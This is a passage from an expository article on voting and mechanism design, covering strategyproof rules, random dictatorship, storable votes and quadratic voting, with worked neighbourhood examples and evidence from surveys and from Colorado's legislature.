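Paul Samuelson objected to this kind of waste, asking why anyone should stop a family from watching a programme when one more viewer costs nothing. The waste grows with the cost of the project. In this example, no fee can raise more than 25 dollars per person, so projects that cost between 25 and 50 dollars per person don't go ahead even though they are worthwhile.

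The waste from exclusion can disappear as the group grows if the total cost stays fixed. The fee can then fall towards zero, so hardly anyone stays out, and Dearden proves that an auction-like rule approaches full efficiency in this case. But exclusion can't help when a project harms people who don't want it, because someone who dislikes the noise or smell of a new plant can't avoid it by declining to pay.

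### Using what people's values have in common

People's values are also likely to be correlated in pollution cases, since news about a chemical affects everyone's view of it. *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information* (Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that this correlation can restore efficient decisions in large groups, even if residents never have to pay anything.

Suppose a plant near 100 residents harms some of them by 20 dollars each, and the share harmed is equally likely to be anything from none to all. A harmed resident thinks there is about a 2 per cent chance that all the others are harmed too, while an unharmed resident puts that chance at only 0.02 per cent. If the plant always runs, its owner can promise each resident 1,010 dollars, payable only if all 100 report harm. On average, this promise is worth 20 dollars to a harmed resident but only 20 cents to an unharmed one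 who lies, so a tiny payment is enough to keep unharmed residents honest.

This is a gamble, like Fay and Gus's bets. Those who suffer harm receive nothing about 98 per cent of the time, and in the rare case when everyone reports harm, somebody has to provide 101,000 dollars. Pesendorfer's efficiency result requires the budget to balance only on average. If it has to balance every time, Pesendorfer finds that the chance of going ahead stays above zero in large groups.

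### Property rights against reform

Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, doubt that correlation helps much in practice. They assume that everyone already knows about any shock that affects the whole group. People may still know a lot about their neighbours' values, but they can infer almost nothing about the group as a whole from their own. Lehrer and Neeman also require the rule to be anonymous, meaning that it depends on how many people gave each report and not on who gave it, and to make similar decisions for large groups with similar reports. Under these conditions, they prove that the outcome in a large group hardly depends on its members' preferences, even if utility isn't quasi-linear.

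A fixed outcome can still be a good one, because the average value in a large group may be predictable enough to choose well in advance. But if the outcome is a change that hurts some people, it violates their right to refuse and keep what they have. If everyone keeps that right, nothing changes. Lehrer and Neeman see this as a conflict between property rights and reform, and as a reason large groups find reform so difficult.

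Owners of American oil fields can gain by running a field as a single unit, and there was general agreement that this was efficient. Yet Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins found that in 1975, more than a century after oil was first discovered in the United States, as many as 60 per cent of fields in Oklahoma and 80 per cent in Texas still weren't fully unified. In case studies of other reforms, Libecap also found that the number of people involved and uncertainty about their gains and losses affected how quickly reform came. These findings fit the theory, but they can't separate the effect of hidden values from the ordinary difficulty of getting many people to agree on a contract.

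The theory doesn't settle whether the right to refuse is worth protecting. If every household on the street of 100 has a veto, about 50 opponents avoid losing 20 dollars each, but about 50 supporters miss out on gaining 30 dollars each.

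## A single decision without payments

Many groups can't use payments. *Efficient compromising* (Börgers and Postl, 2009) points out that spouses rarely pay each other to settle a disagreement, and that voters don't usually have to send money with their ballots. Without payments, a person's report can affect only the decision, so the rule can't charge anyone for exaggerating.

### Why a yes-or-no rule can't use intensity

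Suppose the neighbours split the cost of the drain equally and use a rule that turns their reports into a chance of building it. The chance is 0 or 1, or something in between if the rule uses a lottery. Whatever Ben and Cora report, some report from Ada makes the drain most likely. If she wants the drain, she will submit that report whether her net value is 1 dollar or 1,000.

Under a strategyproof rule, the drain's chance of approval can therefore depend on whether Ada is for or against it, but not on how strongly she feels. The same is true for Ben and Cora, so only the side each person is on can matter. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, prove this for rules that treat everyone alike. Under those rules, the chance of a yes depends only on the number of supporters and never falls as that number rises.

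Requiring truthfulness only in expectation allows slightly more freedom. If people's values are independent, all supporters have the same beliefs about the others and would choose the report with the highest average chance of a yes. That average chance must therefore be the same for all supporters, but the decision in a particular case can still depend on intensity.

In Schmitz and Tröger's example, two people each value a project at −2, −1, +1 or +2, with equal chances. The project goes ahead if both favour it, is decided by a coin toss if one person's gain exactly equals the other's loss, and is otherwise rejected. A supporter gets the project five times in eight whether she reports 1 or 2, and an opponent gets it one time in eight whether he reports −1 or −2, so neither can gain by lying. But the rule doesn't put intensity to any good use. It tosses a coin when one person would gain 2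 and the other would lose 2, yet rejects the project when the loss is only 1.

If the designer can treat members differently, no honest rule does better than the best rule that looks only at who is on each side. A person's expected benefit depends only on the average chance of a yes when they are in favour and when they are against. The designer could therefore replace any honest rule with one that looks only at who is on each side and, for each such division, uses the old rule's average chance of a yes. Everyone would expect the same benefit as before.

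### The best rule that remains

The designer can still use what everyone knows about intensity in advance. *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules* (Azrieli and Kim, 2014) shows that when values are independent, a weighted majority vote has the highest expected total benefit of any rule that gives people no reason to lie. Each person's vote is weighted by how much they can expect to gain from getting their way. If drainage projects usually matter three times as much to Ada as to Ben or Cora, she should have three votes and they should have one each. She would then outvote them on this drain, which is efficient, but also on a project that gained her 10 dollars and cost them 100 each.

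If nobody expects to have more at stake than anyone else, the best rule is a qualified majority, with the same threshold that Drexl and Kleiner found for groups that can use payments.

A group may have to treat its members alike even if it knows some have more at stake. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, found that asking about intensity can help such a group if it has at least three members. In their example, two members nearly always gain 10 or lose 100 from a project, and the third nearly always gains or loses 1. The best vote that treats them alike requires unanimity and is worth about 2.6 to the group on average. A rule that also approves the project when members report +10, +10 and −1 is worth about 5, because the group can tell from the reports which members have the high stakes.

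To keep the third member honest, this rule must also approve the project after some very unlikely reports, such as three losses of 100. Otherwise the third member could block the project by claiming to lose 100. The rule also depends on exact knowledge of how likely each value is, and Azrieli and colleagues note that requiring strategyproofness would rule it out.

Correlation between people's values can also change which rule is best. In another of Schmitz and Tröger's examples, three people vote on a project and are usually in one of two situations. Either most people lose 1 and an occasional person gains 3, or most gain 1 and an occasional person loses 3. Someone who disagrees with the other two therefore tends to care more than both of them combined. Going ahead only when an odd number of people are in favour is honest in expectation here and beats a majority vote, although it looks absurd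 as a general voting rule. The best strategyproof rule in this example follows a unanimous vote and otherwise tosses a coin.

### How much a vote can lose

Suppose a million people vote on a project. Each is equally likely to gain or lose from it, independently of the others. Nearly everyone has 1 dollar at stake, but one person in 10,000 has 10,000 dollars at stake. The efficient decision is worth about 40,000 dollars to the group on average. That decision depends almost entirely on the roughly 100 people with high stakes, whose votes make little difference among a million. A majority vote is therefore worth only about 800 dollars, or 2 per cent of the efficient decision's value. Schmitz and Tröger prove that, with values like these, majority voting is at least as good as any other rule that uses no payments, treats everyone alike and makes honesty each person's best choice. This holds even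 if honesty only has to be best on average over what the others might report. The pivotal tax would leave the group with about 20,000 dollars after its revenue is thrown away.

Schmitz and Tröger prove in *Garbled Elections* that in a large population even the best majority threshold can be essentially no better than deciding at random. This is a worst case, and they also give conditions under which the best threshold is close to efficient.

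Researchers often measure a rule's worst case by its distortion. This is the largest ratio, over all the values people might have, of the best option's total value to the total value the rule achieves. A distortion of 1 means the rule always picks the best option. They usually assume that nobody's value for an option is negative.

If there is no limit to how much people can value an option, the distortion of a majority vote between two options has no limit either, since the losing side could care a million times as much as the winners. Researchers therefore often put everyone on the same scale, for example by assuming that each person has 100 points of value to divide between the two options. In the worst case, just over half the people are almost indifferent and give A slightly more than 50 points, while the rest give all 100 to B. A wins with an average of about 25 points a person, while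 B would have had about 75, so the distortion is about 75/25, or 3. Using the same scale lowers the distortion partly by assuming that nobody has much more at stake than anyone else.

### Three or more options

With more than two options, people can also gain by misreporting their ranking. In the earlier example with three voters, voter 1 prefers A to B to C, voter 2 prefers B to C to A, and voter 3 prefers C to A to B. Suppose they vote between A and B, then between the winner and C. If they vote honestly, A beats B and then loses to C, which is voter 1's least favourite. If voter 1 votes for B in the first round instead, B wins both rounds and voter 1 gets his second choice.

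Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that almost every voting rule has this problem. Their theorem applies to rules that meet three conditions:

- At least three options can win.
- People may rank the options in any order.
- The reports always determine a single winner, without a lottery.

The only strategyproof rules of this kind are dictatorships, where one fixed person's favourite among the options that can win always wins, whatever the others report.

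The theorem still applies if people report numbers instead of rankings. *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) explains why in a footnote. If two reports with the same ranking led to different winners, a person with that ranking would submit the one whose winner they preferred, even if the other was true. So a strategyproof rule without lotteries has to ignore everything in the numbers except the ranking.

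Restricting the possible rankings can allow better rules. If the options lie along a line, such as possible budgets, and everyone prefers options closer to their favourite among those on the same side of it, choosing the middle favourite is strategyproof. But the choice still doesn't depend on how much anyone cares.

Lotteries allow more strategyproof rules, but few good ones. Gibbard proved in 1977 that every strategyproof rule based on rankings is equivalent to choosing at random among simpler strategyproof rules. Each simpler rule either depends on only one person's ranking or always chooses between the same two options. For example, a group could draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them.

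If the group also insists that an option must win whenever everyone ranks it first, the only rule left is random dictatorship, which draws one person by lot, with odds fixed in advance, and chooses their favourite. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the option it ranks first wins.

Random dictatorship gives minorities some chance of winning. In the lane example, it would build the drain one time in three, for an average gain of 20 dollars, compared with 60 for the efficient decision and nothing for a majority vote. When everyone has 100 points to divide between two options, its distortion is about 1.5, half that of a majority vote. But it can never choose a compromise that is nobody's favourite. If two people each value their own favourite at 100 points, the other's favourite at 0, and the same second choice at 90, random dictatorship gives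 them 100 points in total, while the second choice would give them 180.

### Measuring intensity with lotteries

Lotteries can also reveal how strongly people feel. Suppose Fay ranks A above B above C, and is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C. If A counts as 100 and C as 0, B is worth 70 to her. Economists call these numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and assume that people choose the lottery with the highest average utility.

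This scale is seriously limited because it compares Fay's options only with one another. If every outcome mattered ten times as much to her, she would still make the same choices between lotteries. Under an honest rule, there is therefore essentially no way to tell whether she cares more than Gus does. With only two options, everyone's favourite is worth 100 and the other is worth 0, so the scale contains no more information than an ordinary vote. A single yes-or-no question also gives people nothing to trade, whereas a group that faces several questions can let people give up influence on one to gain it on another.

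Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that having people report numerically how strongly they care does not help a group that wants a strategyproof rule. Random dictatorship is still the only such rule if there are at least three possible options, people may value them in any way, and an option that is everyone's favourite must win.

Without the last requirement, a rule can use numbers to some extent. Ehlers and colleagues give an example for someone who ranks A above B above C. If her preference for A over B is stronger than her preference for B over C, she gets a lottery with a quarter chance of A, a quarter chance of B and a half chance of C. If it is weaker, she gets a three-quarters chance of B and a quarter chance of C. The rule gives her whichever lottery she prefers, so she has no reason to lie.

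According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), every strategyproof rule gives each person their favourite item from a menu determined by the other people's reports. The difficulty is that the same outcome has to be everybody's favourite from their own menu. The paper notes that nobody has found an explicit description of all the strategyproof rules for people who evaluate lotteries by their average value.

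Ehlers and colleagues prove that if the outcome of a truthful rule must also vary smoothly with the numbers people report, the rule can use only their rankings. Suppose one person values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and another at 10, 1 and 0. Dividing all of a person's numbers by a million doesn't change their choices between lotteries, so it shouldn't change the outcome of a truthful rule. But after the division, the two people's numbers are almost identical. If nearly identical numbers with the same ranking must lead to nearly identical outcomes, the rule has to treat the two people's original numbers alike too. For truthfulness in expectation, the same argument applies to the average chance of each outcome.

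This objection to using intensity is weaker than it may seem, because the smoothness condition excludes any rule that depends on the ratio between the gap from A to B and the gap from B to C, which is exactly what choices between lotteries reveal. *Ordinality in Random Allocation* (2025) also calls the condition strong. A designer could reasonably accept a rule whose outcome changes abruptly when someone is almost indifferent between all the options.

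### Paying for a compromise with chances

Börgers and Postl study two people choosing a restaurant. One ranks Italian above English above Chinese, the other has the opposite ranking, and both know this. The only private information is how much each person values the English restaurant. If each person's favourite is worth 1 to them and their last choice 0, the English restaurant is the efficient choice when their values for it add up to more than 1.

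Suppose each person's value for the compromise is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the efficient rule, someone who reports r gets the compromise with probability r. If a coin toss otherwise decides between the two favourites, a person does best to report 1 if they value the compromise above one half and 0 if they value it below one half.

To prevent this, the rule can lower people's chance of getting their favourite as it raises their chance of the compromise. Someone with value t who raises their report slightly above r gains t per unit of extra chance of the compromise. For honesty to be best, they must also lose r per unit, so the chance of getting their favourite must be c − r²/2 for some constant c.

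The chances have to add up to one. The compromise wins half the time, which leaves each favourite an average chance of a quarter, so c must be 5/12. Someone who reports 1 would then get their favourite with probability 5/12 − 1/2 = −1/12, which is impossible. With money, the payments based on average effects would solve the problem. Without it, people can only give up some of their chance of getting their favourite, and they can't give up more than they have. Börgers and Postl prove that full efficiency is impossible whenever the two values are independent and come from the same continuous distribution that covers the whole range.

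The loss can be small. In this example, their calculations show that the best honest rule differs from the efficient one mainly in that it rules out the compromise when either person values it at less than about 0.08. This lowers total welfare by only 0.015 per cent, whereas a rule that ignored the numbers would lower it by about 14 per cent. Across the 100 distributions they tried, the loss never exceeded 0.025 per cent when the two people's welfare was weighted equally.

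*Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules* (Kim 2013) extends the idea to cases where people's rankings are also private. Suppose Fay and Gus can put a pond, a lawn or a patio in their yard. All six rankings are equally likely for each of them, and their values are independent. Each person's favourite is worth 100 to them and their last choice is worth 0. Their middle choice is equally likely to be worth anything in between.

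The best rule based on rankings alone is the Borda count, in which each person gives 1 point to their favourite, half a point to the middle option and nothing to the last. Ranking the options truthfully gives each person the best expected result here, because no option is more popular than another beforehand. Kim's rule instead gives the middle option 0.85 points if the person reports a value of at least 71 for it, and 0.35 otherwise. The option with the most points wins, and a random draw settles ties.

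If Fay ranks the pond first, the lawn second and the patio third, and Gus ranks them in reverse, the lawn wins unless both report a low value for it. If both do, they toss a coin between the pond and the patio. While Fay knows nothing about Gus's report, her choice of what to report has these effects:

| Fay's report for the middle option | Chance of her favourite | Chance of her middle option | Chance of her last choice |
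|---|---|---|---|
| 71 or more | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
| Below 71 | 66.7% | 27.4% | 5.9% |

A high report lowers the chance of her favourite by 14.2 percentage points and raises the chance of the middle option by 20.1. She gains from this only if the middle option is worth at least 71 to her, so she does best to be honest. On average, Fay and Gus get a combined 162.5 points, compared with 158.3 under the Borda count and 163.9 if someone knew all their values. Using a little information about intensity therefore recovers about three quarters of the points lost under the Borda count.

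Kim proves that some rule of this kind beats every rule based on rankings when there are at least three options, none expected to be more popular than the others, and at least five people whose values are drawn independently from the same distribution. These rules are truthful only in expectation, so someone who learns what the others will report may do better by lying.

Requiring only approximate truthfulness can also help. Bhaskar and Ghosh (2018), in *On the Welfare of Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, give a rule that meets this relaxed standard and has a distortion close to 1. They also study the rule of choosing the option with the highest reported total, which gives people reason to lie. Its equilibria can be arbitrarily bad, but those that arise from what they call natural dynamics are close to the best possible outcome.

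## Vote budgets and quadratic voting

A group that faces many decisions can limit how often each person claims to care strongly. Anyone who exaggerates on one question then has less influence left for the others, which gives people a reason not to exaggerate even if no money changes hands.

Suppose Fay and Gus have ten questions to settle about their yard and disagree on all of them. Each question is worth either 1 or 3 points of welfare to each person, with equal probability and independently across people and questions. If they decided each question separately in favor of whoever reported the higher value, both would always report 3. The result would be no better than tossing a coin for each question, which would give each of them 1 point per question on average.

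Now suppose Fay and Gus must each mark exactly five of the ten questions as strong. If only one of them marks a question, that person gets their way on it, and otherwise they toss a coin. As far as Fay knows, Gus is equally likely to have marked any given question or not, so marking it raises her chance of winning it from one quarter to three quarters. She therefore does best to mark the questions worth 3 to her.

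If exactly five questions are worth 3 to her, all her reports can be true. If seven are, she has to leave two of them unmarked. On average, about 1.2 of her ten reports are false, and she gets 1.19 points per question, compared with 1.25 if both people were always honest. With 100 questions and 50 marks per person, about 4 of her reports are false and she gets 1.23 points per question.

### Matching reports to expected frequencies

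Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer starts with a target, the decision the group would like to make for each possible set of values. Each person reports a value for every question and must use each possible value as often as the common prior predicts. In the paper's example, two people's values are equally likely to be −2, −1, +1 or +2, so each person must use each number on a quarter of the questions. The rule then applies the target to each question as if the reports were true.

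Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The questions are copies of a single decision problem with a finite number of possible values, and a person's total welfare is the sum of their welfare from each question.
- Each person's values are independent of the other people's and from one question to the next.
- The target is efficient in the sense that, before people learn their values, no other rule would give someone a higher average benefit without giving someone else a lower one.

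There is then an equilibrium in which people lie only as much as their budgets force them to. As the number of questions grows, the share of forced lies falls in proportion to one over the square root of that number, and the chance that any given decision differs from the target goes to zero. With many questions, every other equilibrium gives people nearly the same average benefit. A *Comment* by Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) loosened a bound in the paper's definition of approximate truthfulness, but the theorem still holds.

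The proof relies on the target being efficient, meaning that no change could make one person better off without hurting another. Suppose Fay could gain, on average, by swapping her reports on two questions. Gus would notice no difference, since the swap doesn't change how often she reports each value. The designer could then have built the swap into the target and made Fay better off without hurting Gus, which contradicts its efficiency. With three or more people, the rule must also check for groups whose reports are more correlated than chance would suggest, and it replaces those reports with random ones.

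A person who is as truthful as the budget allows gets nearly the target benefit whatever strategies the others use. Gus might mark his questions carelessly or strategically, but he has only five marks and doesn't know which questions matter most to Fay. The payments based on average effects don't protect a truthful person from other people's strategies in this way.

The rule is still not strategyproof. Suppose Fay and Gus must each assign the values 10, 9 and 5 to three questions, using each value once. Fay's true values are 10, 9 and 5, in that order, and she learns that Gus has reported the same. If she is honest, a coin toss decides every question and she gets 12 on average. If she reports 5, 10 and 9 instead, she loses the first question but wins the other two, which are worth 14 to her.

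The designer also has to know how often each person cares strongly. If Fay cares strongly about eight questions in ten but has only five marks for every ten questions, she has to misreport three of them, and more questions won't help. If the designer knows that one member usually has more at stake, the target can give that person's reports more weight. But that knowledge has to come from the prior, because a fixed budget of reports reveals only which questions matter most to each person.

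When money is available, linking can also get around the impossibility of efficient trade between one buyer and one seller. In another example from the paper, the two trade many objects. There are five possible values, and each person must report each value for exactly a fifth of the objects. They trade an object whenever the buyer reports a higher value than the seller, at the price halfway between the two reports. The buyer can't claim a low value every time, because she runs out of low reports. At the end, either person can cancel all the trades together, but not individual ones, and with enough objects they rarely want to.

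The same budget can cover decisions that arrive over time. Someone who has used up their strong reports must report weak values until the period ends. But this works only if people are patient, since a person who cares little about later decisions has little reason to save strong reports for them.

### Storable votes

Alessandra Casella's storable votes require less information from the designer. Each voter gets the same number of votes and can cast several on one question by giving up votes on others. Jackson and Sonnenschein write that her proposal prompted their work.

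In equilibrium, people cast more votes on decisions they care more about, but the best number to cast is hard to calculate. Columbia University's *Storable votes* reports experiments in which people did cast more votes when they cared more, but did not follow the equilibrium exactly. The decisions were still almost as efficient as the theory predicted.

For large elections, a simple version gives each voter one ordinary vote on every proposal and one bonus vote to add wherever they like. Casella and Sanchez (2022), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, give a formula for its benefit when neither side is expected to be larger or to care more. With k proposals and a bonus vote worth one ordinary vote, the gain over deciding at random is

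(k × average intensity + intensity of the top priority) / ((k + 1) × average intensity)

times the gain from majority voting. If there are four proposals and intensities are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the average is 0.5 and the strongest of the four averages 0.8. The ratio is 2.8/2.5, so the bonus vote raises the gain by 12 per cent. That is a modest improvement, but the organisers don't need to know anybody's values to get it.

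### Buying votes at a quadratic price

Quadratic voting lets people buy votes for or against a proposal, and v votes cost v² dollars. One vote costs 1 dollar, two cost 4 and three cost 9. The proposal passes if more votes are for it than against it.

Suppose a person believes that each vote they buy raises the chance of getting their way by the same small amount p. If the outcome is worth w dollars to them, v votes bring an expected benefit of pwv and cost v², so they choose v to maximise

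pwv − v².

Under quadratic voting, a person who buys v votes pays v². Suppose they value getting their way at w and believe each extra vote raises the chance of that by p. At the margin, a vote is worth pw to them and costs 2v, so they stop buying at v = pw/2. If p is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to their values. With opponents' votes and values counted as negative, the vote total is p/2 times the sum of everyone's values. The total therefore has the same sign as the sum, and the decision is efficient.

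On the lane, suppose each neighbour believes that one vote changes the chance of getting the drain by 10 percentage points.

| | Net value | Votes bought | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | +150 | 7.5 for | 56.25 |
| Ben | −40 | 2 against | 4.00 |
| Cora | −50 | 2.5 against | 6.25 |
| Total | +60 | 3 for | 66.50 |

So the drain goes ahead.

If every vote had the same price, the number of votes people bought wouldn't show how much they care. Given the same beliefs, each vote is worth 15 dollars to Ada, 4 to Ben and 5 to Cora, however many they already have. If votes cost 10 dollars each, Ada buys as many as she can afford and the others buy none. If votes cost 3 dollars each, all three spend everything they have.

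A price that rises faster than the square of the number of votes has the opposite problem, giving strong preferences too little weight. If v votes cost v³ dollars, people buy votes in proportion to the square root of their values. In the neighbours' case, these roots are about 12.2 for the drain and 6.3 and 7.1 against it, so the drain loses. Only a quadratic price makes the cost of the next vote rise in proportion to the votes already bought, so it makes votes proportional to values.

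The group can return the money by splitting each person's payment equally among the others. This gives nobody a new reason to change their vote, because people's own votes don't affect what the others pay. Sharing out the pivotal tax, by contrast, gave people a reason to exaggerate.

Groves and Ledyard proposed quadratic prices in the 1970s for goods that a group can buy in any quantity. Glen Weyl later proposed them for yes-or-no decisions, and Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang independently suggested a version for a special case.

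### Why quadratic voting is not strategyproof

The proportional votes in the table are best only for people who think every vote is equally likely to change the outcome. If Ada learns that the others have bought 4.5 votes against the drain, she needs only slightly more than that, so she can buy 4.6 votes for about 21 dollars and save 35.

If Ben learns the others' votes, he can do more damage. Ada's 7.5 votes and Cora's 2.5 leave a margin of 5 for the drain. Ben can stop it with 5.1 votes, which cost him 26 dollars. With his 2 votes, he would have paid 4 dollars and lost another 40 when the drain went ahead. He is 18 dollars better off, while Ada and Cora together miss a net gain of 100. Under the pivotal tax, he would have paid that 100.

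So the best number of votes depends on what the others do, and three neighbours have no good reason to assume that p is constant. The case for quadratic voting with money relies on large groups, where people know little about how close the vote will be.

### What happens in a large group

Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, studied whether people who choose their votes strategically would still buy them in proportion to their values. In their model:

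- Everyone's net value comes independently from the same known distribution. The possible values cover a limited range with supporters and opponents in it, and the distribution is smooth and has no gaps.
- People are risk-neutral and have quasi-linear utility.
- When the vote total is very close to zero, the outcome changes gradually from no to yes instead of jumping. Lalley and Weyl make this assumption mainly for mathematical convenience, though they suggest that a recount could have a similar effect.

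They prove that as the group grows, expected inefficiency goes to zero in every equilibrium in which people with the same value buy the same number of votes. Their measure of inefficiency runs from zero, if the group always makes the better decision, to one, if it always makes the worse.

The proof covers two cases, one of which is when net values average exactly zero. In that case, everyone buys votes almost in proportion to their value, and the number each person buys shrinks with the fourth root of the group's size, N. Lalley and Weyl conjecture that inefficiency then falls in proportion to 1/N.

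In the earlier example, 10,000 people have net values that are equally likely to be anywhere from −100 to +100 dollars. The chance that one vote matters depends on how many votes people buy, which depends on that chance. The two are consistent when each vote changes the chance of a yes by about 1.2 percentage points. Someone with 100 dollars at stake then buys about 0.6 of a vote for 35 cents, and the group pays about 1,150 dollars in total.

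Quadratic voting raises the same amount on average as the pivotal tax, but the group can return the money and keep nearly all the benefit. Payments based on average effects also allow this, but only if the designer knows the distribution of values. With quadratic voting, the designer doesn't need that information because the price list is always the same. The voters need it instead, because they have to judge how likely a vote is to matter.

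### Rare extreme voters

If the average net value isn't zero, one side is almost certain to be ahead, and votes shouldn't matter much. But if nobody thought votes mattered, nobody would buy any, and a single opponent could then reverse the decision for a few cents. The leading side therefore has to buy enough votes to make such a reversal unattractive to nearly everyone.

Suppose that 10,000 people have net values for a project that are equally likely to be anywhere from −100 to +300 dollars, so the project is worth about a million dollars to the group. Suppose also that the outcome changes from no to yes over a very narrow range of vote totals. Nobody would pay more than 100 dollars to stop the project, and 100 dollars buys 10 votes, so in equilibrium the total settles near 10 votes in favour. Even someone who would gain 300 dollars buys only about 0.003 of a vote.

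An opponent who stands to lose almost exactly 100 dollars will spend nearly that much on votes and block the project. Lalley and Weyl call such people extremists and show that, when the outcome changes sharply enough around a vote total of zero, every equilibrium in a large group includes a small chance that one appears. Without this chance, nobody else would have a reason to buy votes. They prove that the chance falls in proportion to 1/N, and in this example it is roughly 1 in 10,000. The group loses a million dollars when an extremist appears, so the average loss is about 100 dollars.

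Extremists do little harm on average, but the low stakes in the example are a more practical problem. The supporter who buys 0.003 of a vote pays less than a thousandth of a cent for it, so calculation probably has little to do with how people vote or whether they vote at all. *Who Will Vote Quadratically?* (Kaplow and Kominers, 2017) argues that in large elections the number of votes people cast may differ substantially from the equilibrium, partly because whatever brings them to vote may also influence how many votes they buy. If supporters of a measure feel more duty to vote than opponents do, the total will reflect duty as well as how strongly people care.

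### Giving everyone the same credits

Most uses of quadratic voting involve no money. Everyone receives the same number of credits to divide among several questions, and casting v votes on a question uses v² credits. This avoids giving richer people more votes, but it measures how much each person cares about one question relative to the others, not how much they care compared with other people.

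Credits are worthless once the vote is over, so a person gives up nothing by spending them except votes on other questions. Suppose each vote has the same small chance of mattering on every question. A person with B credits does best when the last credit brings the same benefit wherever they spend it, which means casting

xₖ = wₖ √B / √(w₁² + w₂² + … )

votes on question k, where wₖ is their net value for that proposal. If all of someone's values were ten times as large, the top and bottom of the fraction would both grow tenfold and their votes would stay the same.

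Suppose the three neighbours have 25 credits each and vote on the drain and a speed bump.

| | Value of drain | Value of speed bump | Votes on drain | Votes on speed bump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | +150 | −200 | +3 | −4 |
| Ben | −40 | +30 | −4 | +3 |
| Cora | −50 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Total | +60 | −170 | −6 | −1 |

Ada cares much more than Ben about both proposals, but she has no more credits than he does. The drain matters less to her than the other proposal, so she casts fewer votes for it than either of the others casts against it, and the group rejects it. The group approved the drain when members bought votes with money at the same prices.

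Equal credits reveal how each person divides their concern among the questions. They reveal who cares more only if everyone has about the same amount at stake overall, as measured by the square root in the formula. Casella and Sanchez suggest that this may be roughly true when there are many questions. A group could also decide that everyone's concerns should count equally in total, however much each person would pay. That is a defensible view of fairness, but it is a different goal, and Lalley and Weyl's theorem doesn't apply to it.

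According to Casella and Sanchez, nobody has worked out the equilibria of quadratic voting over several elections, and the assumption that each vote has the same chance of changing the outcome is generally false. For example, someone who expects the drain to win easily should spend their credits on the speed bump, even if they care more about the drain.

### Evidence from surveys

In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) compared quadratic voting with the usual seven-point survey scale, which runs from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor". In February 2016 they randomly assigned registered American voters to one of three surveys about the same ten policies, including a higher minimum wage and a ban on abortion. Of those who finished, 1,095 used only the scale, 1,048 used only quadratic voting with 100 credits, and 1,055 used the scale and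 then quadratic voting.

People worked harder on the quadratic survey, spending an average of 132 seconds voting, compared with 102 on the ordinary survey, and changing their answers about five times instead of once. They also had to be more selective. Among people who took both surveys, 13 per cent gave the most extreme answers to at least eight of the ten questions on the ordinary scale, while only 7 per cent cast three or more votes on that many questions when their votes came out of a limited budget.

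At the end, participants could ask for information on how to influence any of the policies. People using the ordinary scale asked for it on 42 per cent of the questions they had answered with "very strongly in favor". The overall rate was almost the same when people using credits had cast three or more votes in favour, but within that group it rose with the number of votes cast. The credits therefore distinguished between strong supporters whom the ordinary scale had grouped together. Part of this advantage may come from having more possible answers, since 100 credits allow anything from 10 votes against to 10 votes for.

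The survey decided nothing, so participants had no reason to exaggerate or to guess how others would vote. The experiment therefore can't show whether quadratic voting keeps people honest when their votes affect a decision. Quarfoot and colleagues also found that surprisingly few people cast zero votes on a question. They suspect that some bought a vote on a subject they were neutral about just to use up their credits. Participants rated the quadratic survey slightly lower than the ordinary one (7.9 versus 8.5 out of 10), and some complained that the budget kept them from saying what they felt.

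### Four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez tested whether vote budgets would lead to better decisions on real political questions. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians online and asked how they would vote on four propositions that campaigners were preparing for that year's ballot. These concerned bilingual education, immigration enforcement, teachers' tenure, and public votes on large bond issues. Each participant also divided 100 points among the propositions according to how important they considered each one. Half then received a single bonus vote, as in the simple version of storable votes, and half used a simplified form of quadratic voting. To give the votes some consequence, the researchers promised that for each proposition that passed, they would give 250 dollars to an organisation supporting it.

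In the simplified form, people could cast one vote on each of the four propositions, or vote on only three, two or one, with each vote weighted 1.2, 1.5 or 2 respectively. These weights are close to what four credits would buy at a quadratic price. Participants concentrated their votes more than the theory says is optimal, with 40 per cent putting everything on one proposition when only 24 per cent should have.

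On all four propositions, both systems gave the same result as a majority vote. A single set of results is weak evidence of how the systems would usually perform, so Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 new electorates at random from each half of their data. They measured welfare by the points on the winning side, on a scale where random decisions score 0 and the best possible decisions score 100 per cent.

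With the votes people actually cast, storable votes recovered 29 per cent of the welfare that majority voting lost, and quadratic voting recovered 64 per cent. But quadratic voting had a much smaller loss to recover, because majority voting already scored 94 per cent in the electorates that tested quadratic voting, compared with 71 per cent in the others. None of the differences in average welfare was statistically significant.

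When a minority won at least one proposition, the overall result was worse than under majority voting in 28 per cent of cases with storable votes and 36 per cent with quadratic voting. A minority is supposed to win only when it cares enough more than the majority to outweigh its smaller numbers, but minorities in these electorates often won without caring that much more.

The welfare measure gives everybody 100 points, just as a credit system gives everybody the same budget, so it can't detect Ada's problem in the speed bump example. The study supports the claim that vote budgets respond to people's priorities, but it doesn't show whether they would do well if some people had far more at stake overall.

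### Colorado's budget bills

The best-known political use of quadratic voting was in the Colorado House of Representatives. According to The Colorado Sun (2019), lawmakers had about $40 million to spend that year and more than 100 pending bills that would together cost over $120 million. In 2018 each House Democrat could vote for 15 bills, which left many bills with about the same support. Chris Hansen, who chaired the appropriations committee, wanted to know which bills his colleagues cared about most.

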